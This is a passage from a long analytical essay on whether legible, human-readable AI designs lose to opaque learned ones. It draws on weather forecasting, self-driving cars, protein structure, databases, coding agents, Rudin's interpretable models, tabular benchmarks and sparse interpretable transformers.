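Meanwhile, learned parts are replacing some of the remaining rules. TempestExtremes, a common program for finding storms in a weather model's output, uses hand-written criteria. Wang and Chen (2026), in *TC-Next*, trained a network to do this. It reduced errors in position by 15–44% and errors in strength by a factor of three to six. Part of that improvement came from satellite images, which TempestExtremes doesn't use.

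### Self-driving cars

A traditional self-driving system has three parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, prediction estimates where each will go, and planning chooses a path. If the car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the system failed to detect the cyclist, wrongly predicted where the cyclist was going or chose a bad path. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor readings into steering and braking commands, and need not produce any of those intermediate results.

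Tesla moved furthest from hand-written rules. In early 2024, version 12 of its software replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and don't use lidar (laser sensors). Engineers can have the network output a map of the space around the car, which makes it less of a black box than the term "end-to-end" suggests, but the car doesn't have to base its driving on that map.

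Wayve, a British company, also uses end-to-end learning without detailed maps. It adapts its software to whatever sensors a carmaker chooses, and a prototype it built with Nissan has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. A learning system can use a lidar's distance readings as easily as pictures, so the choice of sensors is separate from the choice between rules and learning.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, combines the approaches. Its sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, and they use detailed maps. In December 2025 Waymo described a large network whose parts train together and exchange learned numbers, but which also outputs named objects and road features. A separate program on the car checks the path the network proposes. Waymo's researchers had earlier trained models on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that errors in predicting what other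 road users would do fell steadily with more compute, as Sutton would expect, even though some intermediate results were kept readable.

Simulations give a cleaner comparison of planning methods. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that a simple rule-based planner outperformed the learned planners of the time on nuPlan, a test based on recorded traffic. In 2025 researchers at Apple trained a planner by letting simulated cars practise among themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres, without any examples of human driving. It used far more compute than the rule-based planner and beat the best previous results on nuPlan and two other tests. But it received the positions of other cars and the layout of the road as named quantities, so its success does not support removing the boundary between perception and planning.

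The safety record doesn't settle which design is better. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, too few to compare death rates reliably. Tesla's published figures mostly cover cars with a person supervising, so they measure the driver and the software together.

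In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide while continuing on city streets. Closures like this are rare in driving data, and a map made beforehand doesn't show them. An end-to-end system might have done better or worse, but named intermediate results should help Waymo's engineers find out whether the car failed to recognize the patrol cars or recognized them and planned badly.

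### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The laws that govern the folding are well known, but simulating every atom until the chain folds takes too much computation for most proteins. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shape of a single chain, with a median score of about 92 out of 100 in the field's main competition.

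AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 known structures, and its designers built in a good deal of biology and geometry:

- It compares the protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch.
- It updates its estimates of distances in groups of three, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
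- It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a few adjustable angles, and ensures that rotating the whole protein makes no difference to the prediction.

According to Nielsen, the DeepMind researcher Danilo Rezende said progress in protein folding came from combining knowledge of the field with learning. Rezende thought the bitter lesson applied more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. The physicist Kyle Cranmer gave a stronger example from particle physics, where some problems are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the relevant symmetries.

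AlphaFold 3, from 2024, removed part of what AlphaFold 2 had built in. It kept the calculation with groups of three, but it makes less use of related proteins and predicts the position of each atom directly, without rigid pieces or a guarantee about rotation. Instead, it is trained on structures in random orientations. These changes let it also handle DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test it placed about 76% of small molecules correctly, compared with about 52% for Vina. Vina scores each position with a written formula and starts from the protein's true structure. But without the built-in chemistry, AlphaFold 3 sometimes produced overlapping atoms, and about 4% of its predictions on that test had a molecule with the wrong handedness.

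Apple's SimpleFold removed that too in 2025. It uses general-purpose transformer layers and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy on standard tests. But Apple trained it on millions of structures that AlphaFold and similar programs had predicted, as well as on laboratory data, so some of the knowledge that AlphaFold 2's designers had built in reached SimpleFold through its training data.

Protein folding supports Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge becomes less necessary as data and compute grow, but it is weaker evidence about legibility. AlphaFold 2's built-in geometry is easy to explain, but nobody could tell from the model's parameters why a particular protein folds as it does. Removing the geometry therefore simplified the design while making the model hardly any more opaque.

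General-purpose language models are now used to design proteins too. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to each of the five targets tested. The model reasoned and wrote code, and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs worked, but success rates vary greatly between targets, so this figure doesn't show whether the general model is better than specialized ones. A laboratory can test a design even if no one understands the model that produced it.

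### Operating systems, databases and calculators

AI systems now write much of the world's ordinary software, but they write it as explicit code that people can read. In a bank's database, a transfer must subtract money from one account and add the same amount to another, or do neither. A program that did this correctly 99.99% of the time would make 100 errors in every million transfers. Following the rule also takes little computation. A processor adds two numbers in a single operation, whereas a language model that uses 100 billion parameters at each step needs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word.

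More computation doesn't always favour general methods in such problems. Nielsen gives the example of integer factorization, which means finding the numbers that divide a large number. The most general method tries every possible divisor up to the square root, which takes about √*N* steps for a number *N*. A million times more compute therefore lets it handle numbers only 12 digits longer. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, for which this method could have needed about 10¹²⁵ steps. They used the number field sieve, an algorithm based on mathematicians' understanding of number theory.

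A defender of Sutton can reply that these were never AI problems. Nielsen answers that this avoids the difficulty by definition, because it reserves the name "AI" for problems that people have failed to solve with explicit methods. If researchers stop calling a problem AI once someone writes a good program for it, the problems still called AI will be those where learning works better.

History supports Nielsen on at least two problems. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved calculus integrals for his doctorate in AI, and mathematical software now solves them mainly with explicit algorithms. Later in the 1960s, researchers at Stanford Research Institute developed the A* shortest-path algorithm for a robot called Shakey. Navigation programs still find routes by explicit search, though many use learned models to estimate the travel time on each stretch of road. Route planning fits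 Sutton's claim about search, but it is a counterexample to the prediction that legible designs lose.

Still, the reply is partly right. Sutton's essay advises researchers on problems that people can't yet state exactly, and a calculator doesn't bear on that advice. The examples count more against the broader prediction about AI designs, because a useful AI system may need to do arithmetic or keep records. Language models, for example, often handle a long calculation by writing a short program and running it.

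Learned and exact parts can work together in a database. An index helps a database find a record without reading all the others. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues replaced a conventional index with small learned models that predict where the record is. In their tests, the models were up to 70% faster and used far less memory. The program stores each model's largest possible error and searches that range around the prediction, so a bad prediction slows the search but never returns the wrong record.

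### Workflows around language models

Developers face a version of Sutton's choice when they build products on language models. They can write a fixed workflow, such as one that finds the faulty file, proposes a change and then runs the tests. Or they can give the model tools and let it decide what to do. A workflow's procedure is legible because a person can read the steps in advance, even if the model carrying out each step is opaque.

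In 2024 Agentless, a program by Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues, used a fixed workflow to find a bug, repair it and check the repair. With the model GPT-4o it fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in a test called SWE-bench Lite, at low cost. That was more than any open-source agent that chose its own steps had fixed at the time. A year later SWE-agent's developers released a version of about 100 lines that let a model type commands without a fixed workflow. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65% of a different set of SWE-bench tasks. This shows that a capable model no longer needed a fixed workflow to do well, but not how much removing the workflow helped, because the model and the tasks had both changed.

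In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, Zmiev (2026) argues that each new model makes existing workflows obsolete, often while developers are still using them. His best evidence is a test by the programmer Dan Luu, who had coding agents write a data-compression program under 26 sets of testing instructions. Agents with no extra instructions did well above average, and agents given some popular sets of instructions did worse. Zmiev also cites the DeepSWE benchmark, on which a nearly bare agent matched or beat two leading commercial coding tools.

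These comparisons concern software, where a model can run its code and see whether it works. They may not carry over to jobs without such feedback. Zmiev limits his claim to the strongest models and accepts that smaller ones still benefit from workflows. He also thinks many guardrails remain useful. A rule that an agent must get approval before deleting customer records may slow the agent down, but the rule is meant to limit damage, which a benchmark that counts finished tasks doesn't measure.

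### What seems to decide the cases

| Case | Exact rules | Data | Cost of rare errors | Methods in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases and calculators | Complete and cheap to follow | Hardly needed | High, because errors accumulate | Explicit code |
| Hurricanes | Known, but too expensive to apply in full detail | Plentiful for ordinary weather, scarce for extreme storms | High | Learned and physics-based models, with human forecasters |
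| Protein structure | Known, but usually too expensive to simulate | Plentiful | Low if a laboratory checks the result | Learned models with less and less built in |
| Driving | Traffic laws known, but not how people will behave | Plentiful for ordinary driving, scarce for emergencies | High | Learned models, some with readable intermediate results and separate checks |
| Coding agents | None for most tasks | Plentiful | Depends on what the agent can change | Models that mostly choose their own steps |

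A legible design can lose to a learned model even when its rules are exactly right, if applying them takes too much computation. Physicists know the equations for air and atoms, but learned models still overtook simulations in predicting hurricane tracks and protein shapes. Explicit code remains in use where the rules define the right answer and take little computation to follow. In a database, for example, the rules define a correct transfer, so data from more transfers can't improve that definition.

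In all the other cases, learning has an advantage when data is plentiful, and the learned systems are least reliable where data is scarce, as with record-breaking storms and closed freeways. Cranmer's physics example suggests that built-in knowledge is most useful when data or compute is limited.

People use opaque models even where errors are dangerous. Forecasters use Google's hurricane model, although a bad forecast can kill people, because they can compare it with other models and measure its accuracy after every storm. They also give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady. Lowry explains that they avoid large changes from one forecast to the next because people can't plan an evacuation around a track that moves every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, Google's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions shifted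 far more between forecasts.

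## Why legibility might cost performance, and why it might not

The third premise is that legibility reduces performance and that more compute doesn't remove this effect. Most of the systems that lost were hand-built as well as legible, so they may have lost because they were hand-built. Anyone who accepts the premise therefore needs another reason to think that a system performs worse when people can follow how it works.

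### How a learned system overtakes a hand-built one

Suppose engineers write a program that gets 20% of cases wrong, and faster computers do nothing to improve it. Another team trains a neural network whose error, in percent, depends on its compute *C*:

$$\text{error} = 5 + 60 \times C^{-0.3}$$

This has the form of a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or size grows. The 5 is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute the team bought. The exponent sets the rate of improvement. At 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute roughly halves the error above the floor. The network gets 65% of cases wrong with one unit of compute, 35% with 10 units and under 13% with 1,000. It matches the hand-built program when

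$$60 \times C^{-0.3} = 15, \quad\text{so}\quad C = 4^{1/0.3} \approx 102$$

If the team starts with one unit and its compute doubles every two years, this takes a little over 13 years. After ten years the network still gets 26% wrong, so anyone comparing the two systems in the first decade will prefer the hand-built one.

The example assumes that more compute doesn't improve the hand-built program, but it did improve physics-based weather models. The formula also has no term for legibility, so it could equally describe a learned system that people can follow.

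### Three forms of legibility cost

Now suppose the network is opaque and its rivals are legible systems that also learn. Legibility could change the formula in three ways:

- **A fixed multiple of compute.** The legible system needs, say, three times the compute for the same result, so its error is 5 + 60 × (*C*/3)^−0.3.
- **A slower rate of improvement.** The exponent falls to 0.2, which gives 5 + 60 × *C*^−0.2.
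- **A higher floor.** The error levels off at 10% instead of 5%, which gives 10 + 60 × *C*^−0.3.

| Compute | Opaque network | Fixed multiple | Slower rate | Higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% | 26.0% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.0% | 6.3% | 8.8% | 11.0% |

None of these gaps grows in percentage points, but percentage points are a poor measure because the opaque network has less and less error left to remove. A more informative measure is how many times as much compute the legible system needs to match the opaque one.

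| Compute of the opaque network | Fixed multiple | Slower rate | Higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100 | No amount is enough |

By this measure, the gap widens with a slower rate or a higher floor, but not with a fixed multiple. At one doubling every two years, the fixed multiple always causes a delay of about three years. The slower rate causes a delay of nearly seven years when the opaque network uses 100 units, and 13 years when it uses 10,000.

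Researchers have to test a design over a wide range of compute to learn which of these performance penalties it has. At 100 units of compute, the system with the higher floor is the best of the three legible ones, but at a million units it is the worst. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a small, fixed offset rather than a growing penalty.

### What people can write and read

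One reason to expect legibility to keep limiting performance is that human labour doesn't get cheaper as computers do. The first rules in a hand-built system cover common cases, and later ones cover increasingly rare ones. Suppose a system needs one rule for each of a million kinds of case, and the most common kind occurs twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on. Rules for the 1,000 most common kinds then cover 52% of cases, 10,000 rules cover 68%, and 100,000 cover 84%. A team that writes 10,000 rules a year reaches 68% in one year and 84% in ten, and needs another 90 years for the rest. This would produce the plateau that Sutton describes, and Cyc's history looks something like it.

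But this limit applies to writing rules by hand, and a learning algorithm can also produce readable rules. Sarkar's point that people can absorb only so much explanation is more relevant. If a person has to be able to follow the whole model, that limits its size, however much compute its developers have. They can use compute to find the best model of that size, but after that, more compute won't reduce the error. On any task that needs a bigger model, the legible system will therefore have a higher minimum error.

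If only the parts have to be legible, the model can grow, as large hand-written programs do. Whether it then loses performance depends on whether people have concepts for the most useful quantities. Stockfish's developers gained about 90 Elo by using a neural network that combined information in ways nobody had named, which suggests that people lack concepts for some of the most useful quantities in chess.

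### The argument from irreducible complexity

Sutton gives a more general reason to doubt that people can have such concepts. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should build in only methods that can find and capture this complexity.

In 2026 a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued against the hope that a deep enough science of the mind would let engineers write down what each part of it does. The argument drew mainly on a comparison with ordinary software. The computer scientist Alan Kay has complained that Microsoft Windows and Office run to some 400 million lines of code, which he blames on programmers' poor abstractions. The commenter used to agree, but now thinks Kay misunderstands what Word is for. The typesetting program TeX does much of the same work with far less code because it requires users to learn its rules. Word lets people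 put almost anything anywhere, as they could on paper, so its programmers have to provide for all the combinations. On this view, a model of human writing is huge for the same reason. Although its training can be described briefly, it learns an enormous collection of special cases.

The commenter also notes that a small GPT model has about 400 million parameters, and doubts that the match with the number of lines of code is a coincidence. The match is weak evidence, because a line of code and a parameter hold different amounts of information.

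A counting argument supports a narrower version of the claim. There are 2^*n* ways to fill in a table of *n* yes-or-no facts, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened that much. If facts about the world were as patternless as a typical table, no theory could compress them much. They do have patterns, but nobody knows how much would be left once all the patterns were found.

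Others in the discussion objected to this conclusion. One pointed out that researchers sometimes find clean mathematical structure inside a messy network, for instance in how it represents the days of the week. Another said that programmers can modify Word because it consists of simple, reusable components, and most of the odd details matter only locally. The original commenter accepted that people can understand individual phenomena in a network, and was mainly disputing the belief that a far more legible route to AI had been available all along.

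Even if the complexity is irreducible, it doesn't follow that legibility reduces performance. A telephone directory has no short description, yet anyone can read any entry. Like 1a3orn's argument about models of human writing, the argument from irreducible complexity implies only that a very capable system will be hard to survey, whatever its design. To conclude that legibility reduces performance, one must also assume that the best parts are ones people couldn't understand even one at a time, and that doesn't follow from the size of the world.

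### Chips that favour dense arithmetic

Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper, but chips run some calculations much more efficiently than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) says that a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Hooker dates backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affects the error, to 1963, and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks followed in the 1980s. But training a network involves multiplying large grids of numbers, and ordinary processors spent too much time moving those numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips (GPUs), made for video games and animation, do many multiplications at once, and researchers began to train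 networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats with a project a year later that needed two processor cores and four GPUs.

Legible designs, meanwhile, had tools made for them. The languages LISP and Prolog suited logical rules, and most of the specialized AI machines that companies and governments built in the 1980s favoured those languages. Hooker thinks this helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long. It also makes it harder to blame hardware for why symbolic systems later lost, since they had the better tools for most of their history.

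Hardware now favors less legible designs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs where all but 1% of the million weights are zero, each output depends on about ten inputs, so a person can trace it much more easily than in an ordinary network. Only 10,000 multiplications affect the result, but a chip that can't skip the zeros performs all million. Hooker reported in 2020 that chips supported this kind of sparsity poorly, though the first designs that helped had reached the market. She also cites Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks, which were meant to represent how parts fit together into objects, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs.

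Chipmakers have little reason to support unproven AI designs. According to Hooker, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies build for methods that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same concern to generative AI, where chips tuned to transformers could lock in one class of model even if another would be better in the long run.

A chip that suits a design badly mostly multiplies the compute needed for each step by a fixed factor, which better chips could remove. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and none of her cases is a legible system that would clearly have won. She also had doubts about scaling and gave GPT-3's training cost of more than $12 million as a sign of diminishing returns, but companies have since spent far more and got much better models.

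### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For a large class of problems, where the data are tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income, she finds that deep networks and other complex models often do no better than short rule lists or simple formulas. She mocks a well-known DARPA chart that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, because it isn't based on data.

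Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County, Florida, produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

1. a man aged 18 to 20,
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
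3. someone with more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the two have similar rates of both kinds of error. In a separate 2018 study of the same county, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A linear formula that used only age and number of prior convictions was right about 67% of the time, and a more complex learned model with seven inputs about 65%.

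COMPAS is weak evidence about opaque learning systems. Rudin says that experts designed it rather than deriving it with a standard learning algorithm, and that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Dressel and Farid's complex model is a fairer comparison, and it didn't beat the two-input formula either.

Credit scoring gives similar results. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition on data from about 10,000 loan applicants and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a legible model instead and won a prize. She says the two kinds of model performed equally well.

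*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes an older case. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company when it was called Fair Isaac, found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on new cases. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Hoadley reported this in a 2001 reply to the statistician Leo Breiman, who had argued that accurate models generally have to be complex. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm. She says Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow because it covered only linear formulas and decision trees built by a rough step-by-step method.

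Her own method depends heavily on computation. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If the length penalty λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, but CORELS can provably skip most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Search is one of Sutton's two general methods, and here it produces a model that fits on an index card. Because the list is provably the best possible, more compute can't improve it on the same data with the same length penalty.

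Legibility can even raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, including manhole fires, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. The team could read its models, so the power company's engineers could comment on them, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these helped much more than changing the algorithm. Building legible models is slow, though, and Rudin acknowledges that it takes more expertise and harder computation.

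### Why noise favours simple models

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict almost equally well on a given problem. Breiman named the effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the set as

$$\{f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

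Here *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L* is the share of training cases a model gets wrong, *f̂* is the best model in the family, and θ is the tolerance. If the best decision tree gets 30% wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that gets at most 31% wrong. When the set is large and varied, at least one member is likely to be simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out that researchers may be able to show that a simple, accurate model exists before they find one.

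Semenova and colleagues trace large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning chance in the outcome. Whether someone is arrested again depends on finding a job, on whom they meet and on much else that no table records. A short calculation shows one effect. If a model gets a share *e* of cases wrong and chance then flips a share *ρ* of the outcomes, its new error is

$$e' = e + \rho(1 - 2e)$$

Suppose a complex model has 10% error and a simple one has 15%. If chance flips 40% of the outcomes, their errors become 42% and 43%. In a test of 1,000 cases, sampling variation alone would typically move each figure by about 1.6 percentage points, so the complex model's advantage would be hard to detect.

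Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path to the same result. When data are noisy, models that fit the training data closely do worse on new cases. Analysts see this in testing and switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share are close to the best. The experiments support several of these steps. As the researchers added noise to four datasets, the decision trees that did best in testing became shallower. Across 19 datasets, simpler families had a larger share of near-best models. When they flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-best trees rose on average. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that with noisy data, one Rashomon set can contain models that differ widely in complexity.

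But a model counts as near-best only relative to the best model in its own family, and these families were small, with trees at most seven questions deep and formulas with at most four inputs. A large share of near-best models therefore doesn't show that the best short tree matches a large neural network. That conclusion depends on the analyst's tests, in which the simpler family did at least as well. Semenova and colleagues also say that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental, without a tight proof.

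The argument also depends on limited data. With a million test cases instead of 1,000, luck would move each error rate by only about 0.05 points, so the difference between 42% and 43% would be easy to detect.

### Tables in 2025 and 2026

Rudin's preferred legible models include additive models, which give each column its own curve and add up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{prior offences}) + \dots$$

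An algorithm learns the curves, so risk can fall steeply with age and then level off, which a straight-line formula can't represent. A single graph shows how age affects the score.

A plain additive model can't represent every pattern. Suppose two drugs are each dangerous alone but cancel out when a patient takes both. The model should give a high risk score to patients who take one drug and a low score to those who take both or neither. But in a plain additive model, the scores for each drug alone must add up to the same total as the scores for both and for neither, so it can't get all four right. Adding a term for the pair solves the problem until three drugs interact. A table with 30 columns has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a model that covers them all becomes too large to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy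 where complicated interactions dominate, but remain competitive on tables, especially small ones.

For many years, the main rivals of additive models were boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Comparisons have often been close. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a test in which Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with five opaque models, including boosted trees and neural networks, on 20 datasets, and found the additive models competitive. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed published comparisons on real tabular data and similarly concluded that, for many uses, additive models lose only a modest amount of accuracy.

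Not every additive model is easy to read, however. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) complains that the graphs for pairs of columns are often so irregular that a practitioner can't interpret them or check them against what is known about the subject. He restricted each pair to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as models without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs. This suggests that making the graphs usable lowers accuracy only slightly.

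The strongest competition to boosted trees now comes from pretrained networks. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets for *TabArena* and kept 51 that they judged realistic, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. In their first results, boosted trees were still strong, neural networks without pretraining had caught up when given enough time, and pretrained networks did best on small datasets. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* had reported that its best version beat tuned versions of two popular boosted-tree programs in more than 99% of comparisons.

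*TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google network with about 400 million parameters, trained only on artificial tables. Given a real table, the network uses the known cases to predict the unknown ones without further training. It ranked first on the TabArena benchmark among pretrained networks used without tuning. No additive model or single tree-based program made the top 12 for predicting either categories or quantities.

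Those rankings use Elo ratings, which reflect how often a method wins, not by how much. When predicting quantities, TabFM is rated 432 points above RealMLP, the neural network in twelfth place, so it should win about 92% of the time. But its typical error is only 4% lower. When predicting categories, a lead of 332 points comes with an 18% lower typical error. A company that scores millions of loans would want either improvement, but someone choosing a checklist for a clinic might reasonably give up the 4%.

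These results go against one of Rudin's stronger claims. She wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". Some of the TabArena datasets may have little noise, so the rankings don't refute her directly, but pretrained networks now lead on a broad collection of real tables. The results also weaken the argument from limited data, since training on artificial tables lets developers use more compute on a problem that has only a few hundred real cases.

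Kong and colleagues improved their results further by having a language model write code that prepares new columns for each dataset. People can read that code, and an additive model could use the same columns. If language models can supply knowledge of a field with so little human work, the shortage of human labour will matter less for legible designs as well.

### From tables to images, text and actions

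A table with meaningful columns takes a lot of earlier work to produce. To fill in "prior offences", police and courts had to decide what happened, and clerks had to record it. No one has done comparable work on the raw pixels of a photograph, so a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 would be useless however short it was. Rudin herself says that images and language differ from the kind of problem she works on. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the answer involves little chance and a complex model has much more to learn.

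Rudin still sees a place for legible designs in image recognition, and describes a network her group built to identify birds. It compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The group found it about as accurate as the ordinary networks it started from, though harder to train. A user can see which comparisons produced the answer, but the similarities themselves come from layers that nobody can read. The result leaves open how much performance would be lost by making those layers legible too.

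Language fits the division between noisy and noise-free problems less well than Rudin suggests. Chance plays a large part in which word comes next, since many continuations of a sentence are reasonable, yet large networks predict it far better than simple models do. This is because they train on trillions of words, enough to learn faint patterns despite the noise. So simple models are competitive on noisy problems only if the data is also too scarce to reveal the patterns they miss, or if there are few such patterns.

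Systems that act over many steps are even further from Rudin's examples. She assumes a fixed set of cases and one measure of error, but an agent's earlier actions determine which cases it meets later. Small differences in accuracy also compound. If two systems get each step right 99% and 98% of the time, and a job takes 50 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, they finish it about 61% and 36% of the time. A one-point difference that would hardly matter when classifying loan applicants would therefore decide which system people used.

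## What it costs to build a legible language model

Two teams have measured the penalty for legibility by training legible language models and comparing them with opaque ones. OpenAI found that its legible models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the opaque ones. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, reported almost no penalty. The results differ so much mainly because OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable, while Guide Labs tried to make only the last step readable.

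### An early attempt: softmax linear units

A single unit in a language model may respond to legal citations, Korean text and the ends of lists, while each of those concepts is spread over many other units. One explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units.

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage this by changing one formula. Normally a unit passes its sum through a function that ignores the other units. In a softmax linear unit, the output also depends on how large the unit's sum is compared with the others in its layer:

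$$\text{output}_i = x_i \times \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{x_1} + e^{x_2} + \dots + e^{x_n}}$$

Suppose a layer has four units. If a concept gives each of them an input of 1, each outputs 0.25, for a total of 1. If it instead gives one unit an input of 4 and the others 0, that unit outputs about 3.8. A concept therefore produces a much stronger signal when the network concentrates it in one unit.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this increased the share of units that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it might make some concepts easier to read by hiding others more deeply. It also left every unit connected to thousands of others, so people still couldn't follow how one concept led to another.

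### Networks with most parameters set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and removed most of their connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units.

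The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. The algorithm removed parts by freezing them at their average values, so that they carried no information about the particular example. It removed as much as it could while the network still gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

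One task concerns quotation marks. A Python programmer can open a string of text with a single or a double mark but has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (units and channels that carry numbers) and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. Early in the network, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another takes a positive value if the mark is double and a negative value if it is single.
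2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, finds the place where the first unit was active and copies the second unit's value from there. A positive value makes the network close the string with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

A person can check each step. When the researchers disabled only the nodes in their circuits, the network did the tasks much worse, so it had no equally good way of getting the answer without them.

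Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens averages 0.2, and the network closes it correctly. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the network closes it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and found that the full network made it, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

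The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Only the circuit for quotation marks was clearly distinct from the rest of the network. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit had 283 such connections, and the researchers thought that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

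### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. On average, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller, but the sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run.

Part of this is the hardware problem Hooker described. Skipping the zeros during training is also difficult, because the training algorithm must track parameters that are currently zero in case they become nonzero again. And many units become permanently inactive, which wastes compute on any chip. Gao and colleagues expect improvements on several of these points but still think such models "are unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

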